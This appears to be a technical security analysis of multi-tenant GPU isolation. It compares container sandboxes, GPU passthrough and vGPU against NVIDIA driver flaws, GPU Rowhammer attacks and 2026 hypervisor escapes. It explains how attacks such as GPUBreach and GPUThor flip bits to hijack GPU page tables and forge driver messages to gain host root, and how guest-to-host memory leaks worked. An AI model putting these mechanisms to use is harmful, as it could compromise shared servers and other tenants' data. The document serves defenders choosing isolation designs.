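That software shares a lot of code with the ordinary driver. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists the standard Linux driver, the guest driver and the Virtual GPU Manager as affected by the same use-after-free. MITRE's record for CVE-2026-24191, a flaw in the Windows driver, also lists the Manager on Windows Server hosts as affected.

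A guest can't necessarily exploit such a flaw on the host. It has no access to the host's device files, so an attacker would have to find a request to the Manager that reaches the faulty code. Operators should still update the host's software as well as the guests' drivers, because fixing one copy leaves the bug in the other.

Outsiders have trouble judging how well the Manager checks its input. *MaLV-OS* leaves vGPU out of its evaluation because the software is proprietary.

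### Attacks from a guest on the Virtual GPU Manager

NVIDIA's descriptions show that the risk is more than theoretical:

| CVE | Flaw in the Virtual GPU Manager | Attacker in NVIDIA's description |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0146 | Memory corruption | Malicious guest |
| CVE-2025-23284 | Stack buffer overflow | Malicious guest |
| CVE-2025-23285 | Access to global resources | Guest |
| CVE-2025-23352 | Use of an uninitialized pointer | Malicious guest |
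| CVE-2025-33220 | Use-after-free | Malicious guest |
| CVE-2026-24200 | Use-after-free | "An attacker" |
| CVE-2026-24201 | Out-of-bounds access | "An attacker" |

According to GCVE, NVIDIA expected CVE-2025-23285 to cause only denial of service. But a guest that exploited CVE-2025-23284, a stack buffer overflow, might be able to run code (GCVE, 2025). In such an overflow, a program writes past the end of the space it has reserved on its stack, where it also keeps the addresses it will return to. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23352* (2025) also lists code execution as a possible result of the uninitialized pointer flaw, which it scores at 7.8.

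In January 2026, NVIDIA announced CVE-2025-33220, a use-after-free. The attacker starts inside a virtual machine, and the freed memory belongs to software on the host. Virtual machines are supposed to prevent this kind of attack. Tenable's vulnerability scanner entry, *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager 多個弱點 (2025 年 1 月)* (2026), which has the wrong year in its title, listed no known exploit in early February.

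Not all of these flaws give an attacker immediate control of the host's kernel. NVIDIA's software for Linux hosts with KVM includes kernel modules and a background program, and the flaws' short descriptions don't specify which part contains the bug. An attacker who takes over the background program may need another step to control the kernel. But that program runs with high privileges and serves several tenants, so taking it over could be enough to harm them.

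CVE-2026-24200, from May 2026, is less clear. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* (2026) describes a use-after-free of stack memory, which resembles the kind of bug Quarkslab found in the ordinary driver. Possible results include code execution and privilege escalation. Affected hosts include Red Hat and Ubuntu with KVM, VMware vSphere, XenServer, Azure Local and Windows Server, so an operator couldn't have avoided the flaw just by switching between these hypervisors.

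NVIDIA doesn't specify whether an attacker exploiting CVE-2026-24200 is in a guest or already has an account on the host. It scored the vulnerability 7.0, rating the attack as local and complex, with low privileges required and an unchanged scope. CVE-2026-24191 has the same ratings except for a changed scope, and it scores 7.8. If a guest can exploit CVE-2026-24200, 7.8 would be more appropriate, because the attack would cross the boundary between the guest and the host.

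### Can a guest attack the host through CVE-2026-47574?

Sharing one GPU among tenants probably brings the host's driver back as an attack surface, but the published reports don't settle it. NVIDIA announced CVE-2026-47574 on 30 September 2026 as the only critical flaw in its bulletin. WinFuture's *Nvidia stellt wichtigen Sicherheits-Patch für ältere GeForce-GPUs bereit* (2026) reports a score of 9.9 and places the flaw in the Virtual GPU Manager for Linux. The article is written for owners of older gaming cards, who are unlikely to run the Manager, and it doesn't explain what kind of bug this is or where an attacker has to start.

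NVIDIA scored its May flaws with CVSS 3.1. If it used that version again, it must have rated the 9.9 flaw as exploitable over a network and with a changed scope. A flaw with an unchanged scope can score at most 9.8, and one that requires local access at most 9.3.

A simple attack over a network by someone with low privileges can score 9.9 if it does high harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The impact is 6.05 and the exploitability 3.11, so the score is (6.05 + 3.11) × 1.08 = 9.89, which CVSS rounds up to 9.9. If the attack were local and every other rating stayed the same, the score would be 8.8.

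The changed scope fits an escape from a guest to the host. The network rating is harder to explain, since NVIDIA rated CVE-2026-24200 as local. NVIDIA may have reasoned that cloud customers connect to their virtual machines over a network. Or the flaw may be in a part of the Manager that receives data from another machine, in which case an attacker might not need a guest.

An operator should treat CVE-2026-47574 as a route from a guest to the host unless NVIDIA's full description rules that out, because the flaw is in software that several customers' virtual machines rely on.

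### Which kinds of sharing keep the boundary below the driver?

Knowing that a server uses MIG isn't enough to tell where the driver runs, because operators can combine MIG with containers or virtual machines:

- If containers on the host each get a MIG instance, the driver runs in the host's kernel. The boundary is above the driver.
- If one virtual machine gets the whole GPU by passthrough and then divides it with MIG, the driver runs in that guest. The host is behind a boundary below the driver, but the containers in the guest share one kernel and one driver. This suits a customer who wants to run several jobs of their own, but it is a poor way to separate customers from each other.
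- If several virtual machines each get a MIG instance through vGPU, each guest runs its own driver. The hardware also divides the GPU's memory and processing units among them, but the Virtual GPU Manager still handles requests on the host.

The last arrangement is the strongest of the three for tenants who don't trust each other. An exploit for the ordinary driver, such as Quarkslab's, would give an attacker control of only their own guest's kernel. To reach the host or another tenant through NVIDIA's software, the attacker would need a second flaw, such as CVE-2025-33220. vGPU without MIG uses the same drivers in the same places, but the guests take turns on the GPU's processing units.

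vGPU therefore keeps the guest's driver below the boundary but leaves a second, more limited path to NVIDIA code on the host. Whole-GPU passthrough needs no NVIDIA modules on the host, but vGPU needs them to divide the card.

Some virtual machines have no GPU driver of their own. In API remoting, software in the guest intercepts calls to a GPU interface such as CUDA, as *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* describes. A program outside the guest can then make those calls on the guest's behalf. If that program runs on the host, so does the driver that carries out the work. The tenant can't send raw ioctls this way, but still chooses many of the values that the host's driver receives. The boundary is then above the driver, as in gVisor, though a customer might reasonably assume that a virtual machine puts it below.

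## Can an attack that starts in GPU memory get past both designs?

An attack that starts in GPU memory can get past a sandbox above the driver. It would probably not get past a virtual machine that has a GPU to itself, although nobody has published a test against a hypervisor. In 2026, three research groups used ordinary GPU programs to flip bits in the memory of NVIDIA cards, then used those flips to take control of the host. Their attacks exploit a weakness in the memory chips, not a bug in NVIDIA's code, and they rely mostly on standard CUDA features that a filter has to allow.

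### How reading one row changes another

GPU memory is a kind of DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and the chip has to activate an entire row to read any part of it. Each activation slightly disturbs the charge in neighboring rows. This is normally harmless because the memory regularly refreshes every row's charge (every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, the memory on many workstation cards). But a program that activates one row thousands of times between two refreshes can disturb a neighboring cell enough to flip its bit.

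This effect, known as Rowhammer, gets around memory protection because the program reads only its own memory, but the bit that flips may belong to another program or to the driver. Researchers first reported it publicly in 2014, in CPU memory. Newer chips check for heavily used rows and refresh their neighbors early, but they can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also read many decoy rows.

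*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first attack to flip bits on a separate graphics card. It produced eight flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card from the Ampere generation, and such flips reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80 percent. NVIDIA responded with an advisory that mainly recommended turning on error-correcting memory (TechRepublic, *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*, 2025).

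### From one flipped bit to all of GPU memory

The 2026 attacks did more damage because they targeted the GPU's page tables. These tables are in the same GPU memory as the programs' data, and each entry contains the physical address of a page.

Suppose a page table entry points to a page at 1,024 MB, and the bit that flips stands for 16 MB. The entry now points to 1,040 MB. The program uses the same virtual address as before, but it reads and writes a different page. The GPU doesn't block this, because its hardware follows the page tables and has no other record of the driver's original mapping.

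If the new page contains one of the attacker's own page tables, a single bit flip is enough to take over the GPU's memory, because the attacker can then rewrite the table's entries to point at any page, including other programs' data. Each entry also has a field that specifies whether the page is in GPU memory or the host's main memory. By changing that field, the attacker can make the GPU try to access host memory too.

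Few bit flips are useful for this, because the right bit has to flip in a row where the driver has placed a page table. Attackers therefore need ways to influence where the driver puts the tables. In one of the 2026 studies, about 9 percent of the flips were usable.

### GDDRHammer and GeForge

Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards in *GDDRHammer*. They flipped bits on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s and on none of the eight RTX 6000 cards from the newer Ada generation. The vulnerable cards had between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte. An attacker therefore can't find the weak cells on their own card and expect a cloud card to have the same ones.

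Once they had found a suitable bit flip, Hu and colleagues needed 63 seconds on average to read and write all of the host's memory from an unprivileged program. They did this on an RTX A6000 with error correction off, which is the default.

Wan's *GeForge* describes a similar attack that changes an entry one level higher in the page tables to point to a counterfeit table. The attack also gave root access on the host. Tom's Hardware reported 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a gaming card, and 202 on an RTX A6000.

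Both attacks give the attacker control of the GPU's memory, whether the IOMMU is on or off, but they reach the host only if it is off. Tom's Hardware got this backwards when it wrote that GeForge works "even when IOMMU is disabled". According to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings, so operators should check that it is on.

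NVIDIA's advice to Hu and colleagues was again to turn on error correction. Error correction uses 6.25 percent of the card's memory and can slow programs by up to 10 percent, which may be why some cloud providers leave it off.

### GPUBreach and the driver's second attack surface

GPUBreach, the attack that gained root with the IOMMU on, exploited the pages that the IOMMU must let the GPU access. The driver and the GPU exchange messages through buffers in main memory. Normally only trusted parts of the GPU, such as the GSP, write the GPU's messages. But an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can write to the same buffers and replace a message before the driver reads it.

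Lin and colleagues found that the driver used values from these buffers without checking them. One value gives the number of blocks in a message from the GSP. The driver copies that many blocks into a private buffer with room for 16. If the number is higher, the driver writes past the end of the buffer and overwrites pointers it uses later. An attacker who chose the new pointers could make the driver write a chosen value almost anywhere in kernel memory. Lin and colleagues used this to change their process's user identity to root.

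The IOMMU worked correctly throughout. The GPU wrote only to pages it had permission to use. The damaging write came from the driver, which runs on the CPU with full kernel privileges.

The driver therefore has two attack surfaces. The first is mainly the ioctls that programs call. The second is everything the driver reads from the GPU or from memory the GPU can change. nvproxy can check a structure that a program passes in an ioctl, but it never receives the messages that the GPU writes for the driver. A filter outside the driver can't fix this. The driver itself would have to copy each message to memory that the GPU can't reach and check the copy before using it, as nvproxy does with some requests from programs.

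Lin and colleagues found dozens of places on this second surface where the driver used data from the GPU without proper checks. Some were in the code that handles GPU page faults, where NVIDIA had written checks that run only in debugging versions of the driver.

Lin and colleagues demonstrated the complete attack on only one RTX A6000, with error correction off, and they assumed that an attacker could learn the kernel's addresses by some other method. Finding each usable bit flip took about three hours, and taking control of the GPU's memory then took less than 20 seconds. The attack also left the GPU unusable until it was reset.

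The driver flaw is more widespread than the bit flips. Lin and colleagues confirmed it in driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, and they reproduced the attack's last stage on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU and an L4 server card by simulating the flips. They used Rowhammer only to control what the GPU writes. An attacker who took over the GSP through a firmware bug could probably send the driver the same false messages, though nobody has shown this. Moving driver code into the firmware therefore protects the host less than it seems to, because an attacker who controls the GSP can still attack the kernel module.

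Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025. NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. An updated notice would help operators protect the card's memory, but it wouldn't add the missing checks to the driver.

### GPUThor and error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits with each small group of data. The usual kind can correct one flipped bit in a group and detect two. If three bits flip, the result can look like a single error in a fourth bit. The memory then flips that fourth bit as well and passes the data on as correct.

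ECC worked against the earlier attacks because two of their bit flips almost never landed in the same 16-byte group. Hu and colleagues got 758 flips per gigabyte on one A6000. If those flips were spread at random over the 67 million groups in a gigabyte, the expected number of pairs sharing a group would be 758² ÷ (2 × 67 million), or about 0.004. That number grows with the square of the number of flips, so an attack that caused many more flips could defeat ECC.

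Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) built one in *GPUThor*. Earlier attacks spent much of their time on decoy rows, but GPUThor activates the rows next to its target far more often than the decoys. It produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000 with ECC off. The same formula gives about 98 pairs per gigabyte, or 49 in the half gigabyte that the researchers tested, where they found 53. They also flipped bits on the RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000, with up to 378,000 flips per gigabyte on the A5000.

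Lin and colleagues tested only the A6000 with ECC on, because the other three cards were rented and the provider didn't offer that setting. In four banks (separate sections of the memory), they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one that it missed.

The missed error was the most useful to an attacker, because the GPU kept running. The researchers added GPUBreach's last stage and gained root on the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on. The detected errors were also dangerous, because the GPU kept using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stopped it. That was long enough to gain root if the IOMMU was off, again assuming the attacker knew the necessary kernel address.

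One missed error on one card is a small sample, so it's hard to estimate how often an attacker would succeed. ECC is still worth turning on. With it off, the page-table attack took about a minute on each of the four cards, including the search for a usable flip, while the preparation alone took four days with it on. An operator might notice an attack that long, since corrected errors increase a counter that administrators can watch. However, Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

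ECC also gives attackers a new way to disrupt service. On these cards, each uncorrectable error stops every program on the GPU and forces a reset. Lin and colleagues caused about one such error an hour on the A6000. Within 18 hours, the card had recorded enough errors in one bank to qualify for replacement as defective.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that the attack gives root access on all four cards with ECC on, but the paper shows this only for the A6000. The article also reports that NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026 and that the exploit code was due to become public on 15 November.

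| Attack | Cards with bit flips | Conditions for the attack on the host | Result | NVIDIA's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000s | ECC off, IOMMU off | Access to all host memory | Advised turning on ECC |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | ECC off, IOMMU off | Root | ECC, under its 2025 advice |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | ECC off, IOMMU on | Root | Said it might update its notice |
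| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | ECC on, IOMMU on (A6000 only) | Root | New notice in August 2026 |

### Are data-center cards with HBM vulnerable?

NVIDIA's most powerful data-center cards, such as the H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips beside the GPU. The GPUThor tests produced no bit flips on the A30, the only HBM card tested, or on the A10, L4 and L40, which are data-center cards without HBM. The tests covered one gigabyte of memory on each card.

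These results are encouraging but don't prove that the cards are safe. The A10 uses the same GPU chip design as the vulnerable A6000, so the difference may lie in the memory chips or their defenses. A different access pattern might still work. Hu and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that flipped bits in HBM2 chips. According to the GPUBreach paper, NVIDIA's notice suggests that several generations may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell.

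An operator with H100s therefore has less reason to worry about Rowhammer than one with A6000s. But containers that use an H100 still need the same kind of driver on the host, and that driver may have the same unchecked buffers.

### If the driver runs in the host's kernel

A container gives little protection against GPUBreach. The attack starts from an unprivileged CUDA program, and Lin and colleagues name containers on shared GPUs as one of its targets. Giving each container its own GPU would protect the other tenants' GPU memory, but the GPUs would still exchange messages with a driver in the host's kernel.

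Nobody has published a test of these attacks under gVisor. gVisor would probably not stop the bit flips, because the repeated reads happen in GPU code that a program submits through the doorbell. nvproxy could block the calls for managed memory, which GPUBreach used to control where page tables were placed. But GDDRHammer achieved much the same with ordinary GPU memory, so blocking those calls would be a weak defense.

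gVisor might make the last stage harder by hiding the kernel addresses that the attacker needs. Changing a sandboxed process's identity to root also wouldn't remove the sandbox, but the attacker could alter the kernel's records that confine the Sentry instead.

Operators who keep the driver on the host should make sure the IOMMU is on. Containers run normally without it, so operators may not notice if it is off.

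### If the driver runs in a guest

With whole-GPU passthrough, the driver's message buffers are in the guest's memory, so the last stage of GPUBreach would corrupt the guest's kernel. The table separates what researchers have shown from what follows from the design.

| Stage | Driver in the host's kernel | Driver in a guest with its own GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Flip bits from a CUDA program | Shown | Shown on rented cards in virtual machines |
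| Take over the GPU's page tables | Shown | Shown on rented cards, with ECC off |
| Access main memory directly | Shown with the IOMMU off | Inference: reaches the guest's memory only |
| Corrupt the driver's buffers | Shown, with root on the host | Inference: root in the guest |

The evidence from virtual machines comes from GPUThor, which caused bit flips on rented cards from inside guests that the testers controlled. Virtualization therefore doesn't prevent the flips. None of the four attacks broke out of a guest.

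GDDRHammer and GeForge might work better against the guest's kernel than against a well-configured host. With passthrough, the IOMMU is on but normally lets the GPU access all of the guest's memory. A hostile program in the guest, such as a poisoned model, could then use either attack to read and change the guest kernel's memory directly, without GPUBreach's last stage.

A tenant with root in the guest can already write the GPU's page tables, so Rowhammer offers no obvious new way to reach the host's memory. The GPU's firmware may be an exception, because parts of it run from GPU memory that even the driver can't change. Flipping bits there might let a tenant alter the firmware after its signature has been checked. This is speculation, and the IOMMU would still restrict the GPU's access to host memory.

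The host could also make the driver's mistake of trusting values it reads from the GPU, as Xen's interrupt code once did. But with passthrough, the host doesn't need to interpret the GPU's messages about memory, faults and finished work, so a compromised GPU has far fewer values to falsify.

vGPU offers less certainty. Several guests have data on one card, so a flip caused by one guest could in principle change another's data or page tables. The Virtual GPU Manager also exchanges data with the GPU from the host, and it shares code with the ordinary driver. If it has the same unchecked buffers, and if a guest could make the GPU write to them, the attack would reach the host. GPUBreach's authors expect their method to fail when several vGPUs take turns on one GPU, because that setup disables unified memory. GDDRHammer's use of ordinary memory makes this less reassuring. Until someone tests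 it, operators should avoid sharing RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 or A6000 cards among tenants who don't trust each other.

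## Should the security boundary sit below the driver?

For tenants who don't trust each other, the boundary should sit below the driver. A virtual machine with its own GPU keeps the driver's bugs out of the host's kernel, which no sandbox above the driver can do. But the host's safety then depends on the hypervisor and the code around it, and researchers broke through that layer several times in the second half of 2026. An operator who worries mainly about malicious packages rather than hostile customers could reasonably settle for gVisor.

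### The argument for a virtual machine

The case for moving the driver goes like this:

1. The NVIDIA driver is a large body of C code with full kernel privileges, and ordinary programs can reach much of it.
2. Researchers keep finding serious bugs in it, including some that any GPU user can exploit.
3. A filter has to permit the commands CUDA needs, and it can't recognize every harmful use of them.
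4. An attacker in a sandbox above the driver will therefore sometimes have a usable bug, and that bug will be in the host's kernel.
5. A hypervisor can confine the driver's bugs to a guest, and it is harder to break than the driver.
6. Operators should therefore treat the driver as part of the tenant's untrusted code and run it in the tenant's virtual machine.

There is good evidence for the driver's size, its recurring bugs and the limits of filtering. The claim that the hypervisor is a safer boundary is weaker, because a tenant in a virtual machine can also attack the device emulation code, the host's network code and the GPU's own registers. For the claim to be true, all of these have to be more secure than the driver.

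Edera makes this argument most forcefully. Marczykowski-Górecki and Xen's developers support parts of it, with reservations. Docker and Kata offer working versions of the design.

### Edera's driver zones

Edera wants operators to treat the NVIDIA driver as an untrusted component in a sandbox. Passthrough does this by running the driver in the tenant's environment, while Edera's product runs it in a separate, isolated environment.

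The tenant's container runs in one "zone", which has its own kernel and no NVIDIA modules. When a program there issues a GPU ioctl, software forwards the request to a separate driver zone, where `nvidia.ko` carries it out. The host's kernel never loads NVIDIA's code. Edera compares this to Xen's driver domains, an older design in which one virtual machine runs a device's driver for the others.

The tenant in this design doesn't control the GPU's registers. A hostile tenant would have to take over the driver zone before trying the register writes that froze Golem's test hosts, whereas a tenant with passthrough can try them immediately. But the forwarding software is new code that reads the tenant's requests, and Edera's article doesn't specify which requests the software refuses.

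Edera acknowledges that an attacker who compromises a driver zone can read the data of the tenant that zone serves, but says other tenants stay safe. That is true only if each tenant has a separate driver zone. If two tenants shared a GPU through the same zone, a driver exploit would probably expose both.

Several of Edera's factual claims make the alternatives to its product look worse than they are.

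| Edera's claim | Assessment |
|---|---|
| A container with a GPU gets direct access to the driver in the host's kernel | Correct |
| A driver exploit exposes every container on the machine | Correct for containers that share the host's kernel |
| Without MIG, tenants' data in GPU memory has no boundary between it | Wrong. The GPU enforces separate page tables for each program, although the host's driver fills them in |
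| Standard Kubernetes has no mitigation for driver exploits | Debatable. Kubernetes clusters can use gVisor with nvproxy, or Kata |
| NVIDIA's drivers measure gigabytes | Misleading. The compiled core of the open kernel module is 6.3 MB |
| No hypervisor can contain a compromise of the GPU's firmware | Too pessimistic. The IOMMU still limits which host memory the GPU can reach |

None of these errors affects Edera's main point, that a bug in `nvidia.ko` does less damage outside the host's kernel.

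### Attacks that don't need the GPU driver

Edera also calls driver exploits the biggest single risk in the GPU stack. The best counterargument is that most attackers have easier options, because an ordinary container exposes the rest of the Linux kernel too, and 2026 was a bad year for kernel security.

One flaw, Copy Fail, had been in the Linux kernel since 2017. According to the University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), a researcher reported it to Linux's security team on 23 March, and the details became public on 29 April. Within 24 hours, an exploit that reliably gave root access was publicly available. By 30 April, real attacks had been reported.

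Edera's *Dirty Frag* describes another exploit, published on 7 May, that gave an unprivileged user root on most major Linux distributions. In July, AlmaLinux (2026) announced fixes for GhostLock, a use-after-free bug that let a program escape from a container without special privileges. The NVIDIA driver has far fewer public exploits, and the NHN Cloud breach is the only clear report of a real attack on it.

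Linux probably still has many undiscovered bugs. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes an automated search that confirmed 948 flaws that could let a local user gain privileges. The search cost $1.2 million in model use, or about $1,270 per flaw. NVIDIA's modules aren't part of the official kernel, so the count probably doesn't include them. Some of the 948 may be in features that a container can't reach, but an attacker needs only one reachable flaw.

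gVisor blocks many of these attacks even when the sandbox has GPU. Google Cloud's *GKE* (2026), a feed of security bulletins for its Kubernetes service, covers four Linux flaws announced between 14 March and 7 April. Google rated all four as high severity, and none affected clusters using GKE Sandbox. The default restrictions in Autopilot, Google's more closely managed type of cluster, also stopped three of them. The fourth, CVE-2025-38616, affected Autopilot too, so gVisor made the difference there.

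gVisor doesn't cover everything outside the driver either. Google Cloud warned of flaws in containerd, the host program that prepares and starts containers. A malicious image could exploit them before gVisor had even started. Trend Micro made a similar warning about the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which also works on the host. Virtual machines don't automatically solve this problem, because Kata clusters can use containerd on the host as well.

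All this is a strong reason to choose gVisor over an ordinary container, but a much weaker reason to choose it over a virtual machine, because an attacker who used Copy Fail in a virtual machine would take over only the guest's kernel. A virtual machine protects the host's kernel from both ordinary Linux exploits and NVIDIA driver exploits. An operator needs some other reason, such as cost, to prefer gVisor to a virtual machine.

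### What virtual machines cost

A container can start using a GPU as soon as the operator makes the device files available, because the host's driver is already running. A new virtual machine first has to boot a kernel, load the NVIDIA modules and initialize the GPU. This delay is negligible for a week-long training job but significant for an AI agent that needs a GPU for ten seconds. Operators can avoid it by keeping spare virtual machines running, but the GPUs assigned to them sit idle until they are needed.

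Virtual machines also use more main memory. According to gVisor's security model, a guest's kernel usually keeps its own file cache, which can duplicate data held elsewhere on the machine. For example, if eight containers read the same 10 GB model file, the host can serve them all from one cached copy, while eight virtual machines may each cache their own, using 80 GB in total. gVisor leaves more of the caching to the host, which saves memory but makes some programs slower.

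With passthrough, the host also can't easily take back memory that a guest isn't using. The GPU may access any page assigned to the guest, so the host normally has to keep all of those pages in place.

The biggest drawback of passthrough is often that it reserves a whole GPU for one tenant, who may not use all of it. vGPU reduces this waste, but it puts NVIDIA code back on the host.

### PwnEscape: reading a host's memory through network packets

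On 18 August 2026, Vercel, a cloud company, offered a total of $1 million to researchers who could break out of its sandboxes. Vercel runs each customer's code in a small virtual machine managed by Firecracker, on physical servers rented from Amazon.

Within three days, Paulos Yibelo and colleagues at the security firm pwn.ai found a way to attack the host, using GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. *PwnEscape* explains that the flaw was in Linux's network code, not in the hypervisor.

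Network packets carry a checksum, a number used to detect whether data changed in transit. To save time, a guest can send the host a packet with an unfinished checksum and two numbers that determine where the host writes the result. The host checked the packet's header before completing the checksum, so a guest could supply false numbers to make the host write into the header after the check. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-99999* (2026), the host then used the wrong header length when it split the packet into smaller pieces.

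The pieces could carry some of the host's memory back to the guest. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that each packet leaked about 32 bytes, and that the attack worked against Vercel's live sandboxes. At 100,000 packets a second, the attack would leak about 3.2 MB a second, though not necessarily data the attacker wanted. Vercel found no sign that anyone in the challenge had read customers' files or secrets.

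On their own machines, Yibelo and colleagues also crashed a host with two packets and gained root on it. They didn't attempt either on Vercel's production servers. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* covers a later demonstration against Firecracker.

None of these accounts mentions GPU hosts, but the flaw does not depend on whether the host has a GPU. The attacker has to control a guest, and the host's Linux kernel has to process the guest's packets using the checksum numbers the guest supplied. A KVM server that gave its GPU guests ordinary virtual network cards probably met both conditions before the fix. A server that assigned each guest a physical network card, or a virtual function of one, may have avoided the problem because the packets can bypass the host's network code.

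### CVE-2026-99312: reading 127 GB from a DigitalOcean host

The flaw announced in November was in KVM itself. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that Oren Yomtov of Terra Security rented a virtual machine from the cloud company DigitalOcean and read about 127 GB of the host's memory from inside it. On a shared server, that memory can include data from other customers' virtual machines.

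KVM confines each guest with a page table that translates the guest's addresses into real memory. The processor finds this table through a pointer. Some hosts allow nested virtualization, in which a guest runs its own virtual machine. If a reset signal stopped the inner machine at the right moment, KVM did not restore the outer guest's pointer, which then referred to a page the kernel had already freed. Once the kernel reused that page, the guest could fill it with false entries pointing to any memory on the host.

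This bug is a use-after-free, the same type that Quarkslab exploited in NVIDIA's driver. A 2022 fix for a different KVM flaw introduced it, and it stayed in the kernel for almost four years.

The researchers mapped DigitalOcean's memory as read-only and tested writing on their own server, where the guest changed 32 bytes in the host's kernel. These results are hard to reconcile with Red Hat's preliminary rating of 5.6 out of 10, which assumes that the flaw causes only denial of service. The Linux kernel team scored the flaw 8.8.

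An attacker needs root in a guest, a host with an AMD processor, and nested virtualization switched on. Many GPU servers have AMD processors, and customers who rent whole virtual machines usually have root. Nested virtualization is the condition most likely to be missing, because a CUDA program doesn't need it. A GPU host that met all three conditions was probably vulnerable, although no such host appears in the published tests.

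Two other KVM flaws that year also involved nested virtualization. Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available* explains that one, from July, didn't affect clouds without nested virtualization. The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) describes the other, from September, on hosts with ARM processors. That flaw could matter for servers with NVIDIA's Grace processors, which are ARM-based.

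### Is the hypervisor still the better boundary?

Given these escapes, it is unreasonable to treat a virtual machine as a guarantee of isolation. Google Cloud (2026) patched another KVM flaw, CVE-2026-64561, that could let a guest escape, though the company had observed no attacks. AI tools are also making such bugs easier to find in both hypervisors and drivers.

gVisor's developers had long cautioned against trusting virtualization hardware for its own sake. In its security model, gVisor points out that a virtual machine's safety depends on what the host exposes to it, and that the code emulating its devices can be more complicated than an ordinary system call. PwnEscape is a good example, because a guest attacked the host through a feature meant to speed up its network card. But gVisor's comparison leaves out GPUs. Adding one to gVisor exposes the host's NVIDIA driver, while adding one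 to a virtual machine exposes VFIO and the card's registers.

An operator can turn off much of what made the KVM attacks possible. Disabling nested virtualization blocks Januscape and CVE-2026-99312 without affecting most GPU customers. The driver has no comparable switch, because CUDA needs the calls programs use to allocate, map and free memory.

The evidence from GPU attacks also favors the virtual machine. Researchers have published at least two ways to take over a kernel through NVIDIA driver bugs, and two more that use Rowhammer and work with the IOMMU on. They have crashed hosts that use GPU passthrough, but haven't publicly shown a GPU being used to read or control such a host. The lack of a public example is weaker evidence than it looks, because fewer people may have tried to attack passthrough.

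The answer depends largely on what the operator already runs. A cloud provider that rents out virtual machines is already exposed to hypervisor flaws, so putting each tenant's driver in a separate guest removes the risk of a shared driver and adds mainly the risks of passthrough. A company that runs containers directly on physical servers would be newly exposed to hypervisor flaws. The change would still usually lower its overall risk if its tenants were strangers, because the virtual machine also keeps them from reaching most of the host's system calls.

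### Patching the driver on the host or in the guest

If the driver runs on the host, the operator can fix a bug once for every tenant, but has to stop all the GPU jobs on the machine first. With gVisor, nvproxy also has to support the new driver version.

A host can stay exposed to the bugs Quarkslab found even after NVIDIA releases a fix. Suppose an operator's longest jobs take 14 days. If the operator stops accepting new jobs on a machine the day the fix is released, then waits for the current ones to finish before replacing the driver, the machine can stay exposed for up to 14 more days.

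| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Quarkslab reports the bugs to NVIDIA | 0 |
| 9 October | NVIDIA releases fixed drivers, and the operator stops new jobs | 113 |
| 14 October | Quarkslab publishes its exploit | 118 |
| 23 October | The last job ends, and the operator installs the fix | 127 |

The host is exposed for nine days to an exploit that anyone can download. The operator could shorten this period by stopping jobs early, but could do nothing about the 113 days before a fix existed. If the driver ran in guests, the host's kernel would not be exposed to these bugs during any of the 127 days.

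gVisor's support for a new driver can arrive during the wait and cause no extra delay. If it arrived on 30 October, the operator would have to run the old driver for another week or leave the machine idle. This matters only for bugs that nvproxy would forward, and it would probably have blocked Quarkslab's.

Operators often take much longer than 14 days to update their drivers. After NVIDIA's May 2026 bulletin, an operator that maintains servers for a financial company listed its driver versions in a question on NVIDIA's forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*. Eight of its 11 servers had versions older than the October 2025 fixes. The servers weren't connected to the internet, and the operator asked whether it still had to update them. Disconnecting servers keeps outsiders away, but someone could still bring in a poisoned model.

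An outdated driver in a guest doesn't put the host at risk, but it still endangers the tenant's own data, and customers who manage their own guests may postpone updates indefinitely. A provider can offer a new guest image with a fixed driver. New jobs start from that image immediately while old jobs finish in their existing guests, so nobody has to empty the machine. vGPU loses part of this advantage because the operator also has to update NVIDIA's software on the host.

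Hypervisors have exposure windows too. Linux's KVM developers learned of CVE-2026-99312 on 21 October 2026 and merged a fix on 2 November, but the fixed kernels came out on 17 November, a day before Terra Security published its analysis. In the 15 days between the merge and the release, a skilled reader could have spotted the change in the public source and worked out the bug. Debian's stable releases still lacked the fix on 21 November, according to KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312*.

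Operators can sometimes repair a running host. DigitalOcean fixed CVE-2026-99312 with a live patch, which changes the kernel's code in memory without a restart. Lisko's *Patching at Fleet Scale, Twice* describes how the company did the same for Januscape on most of its servers. Several hundred hosts with older kernels needed other measures, such as moving customers' virtual machines elsewhere.

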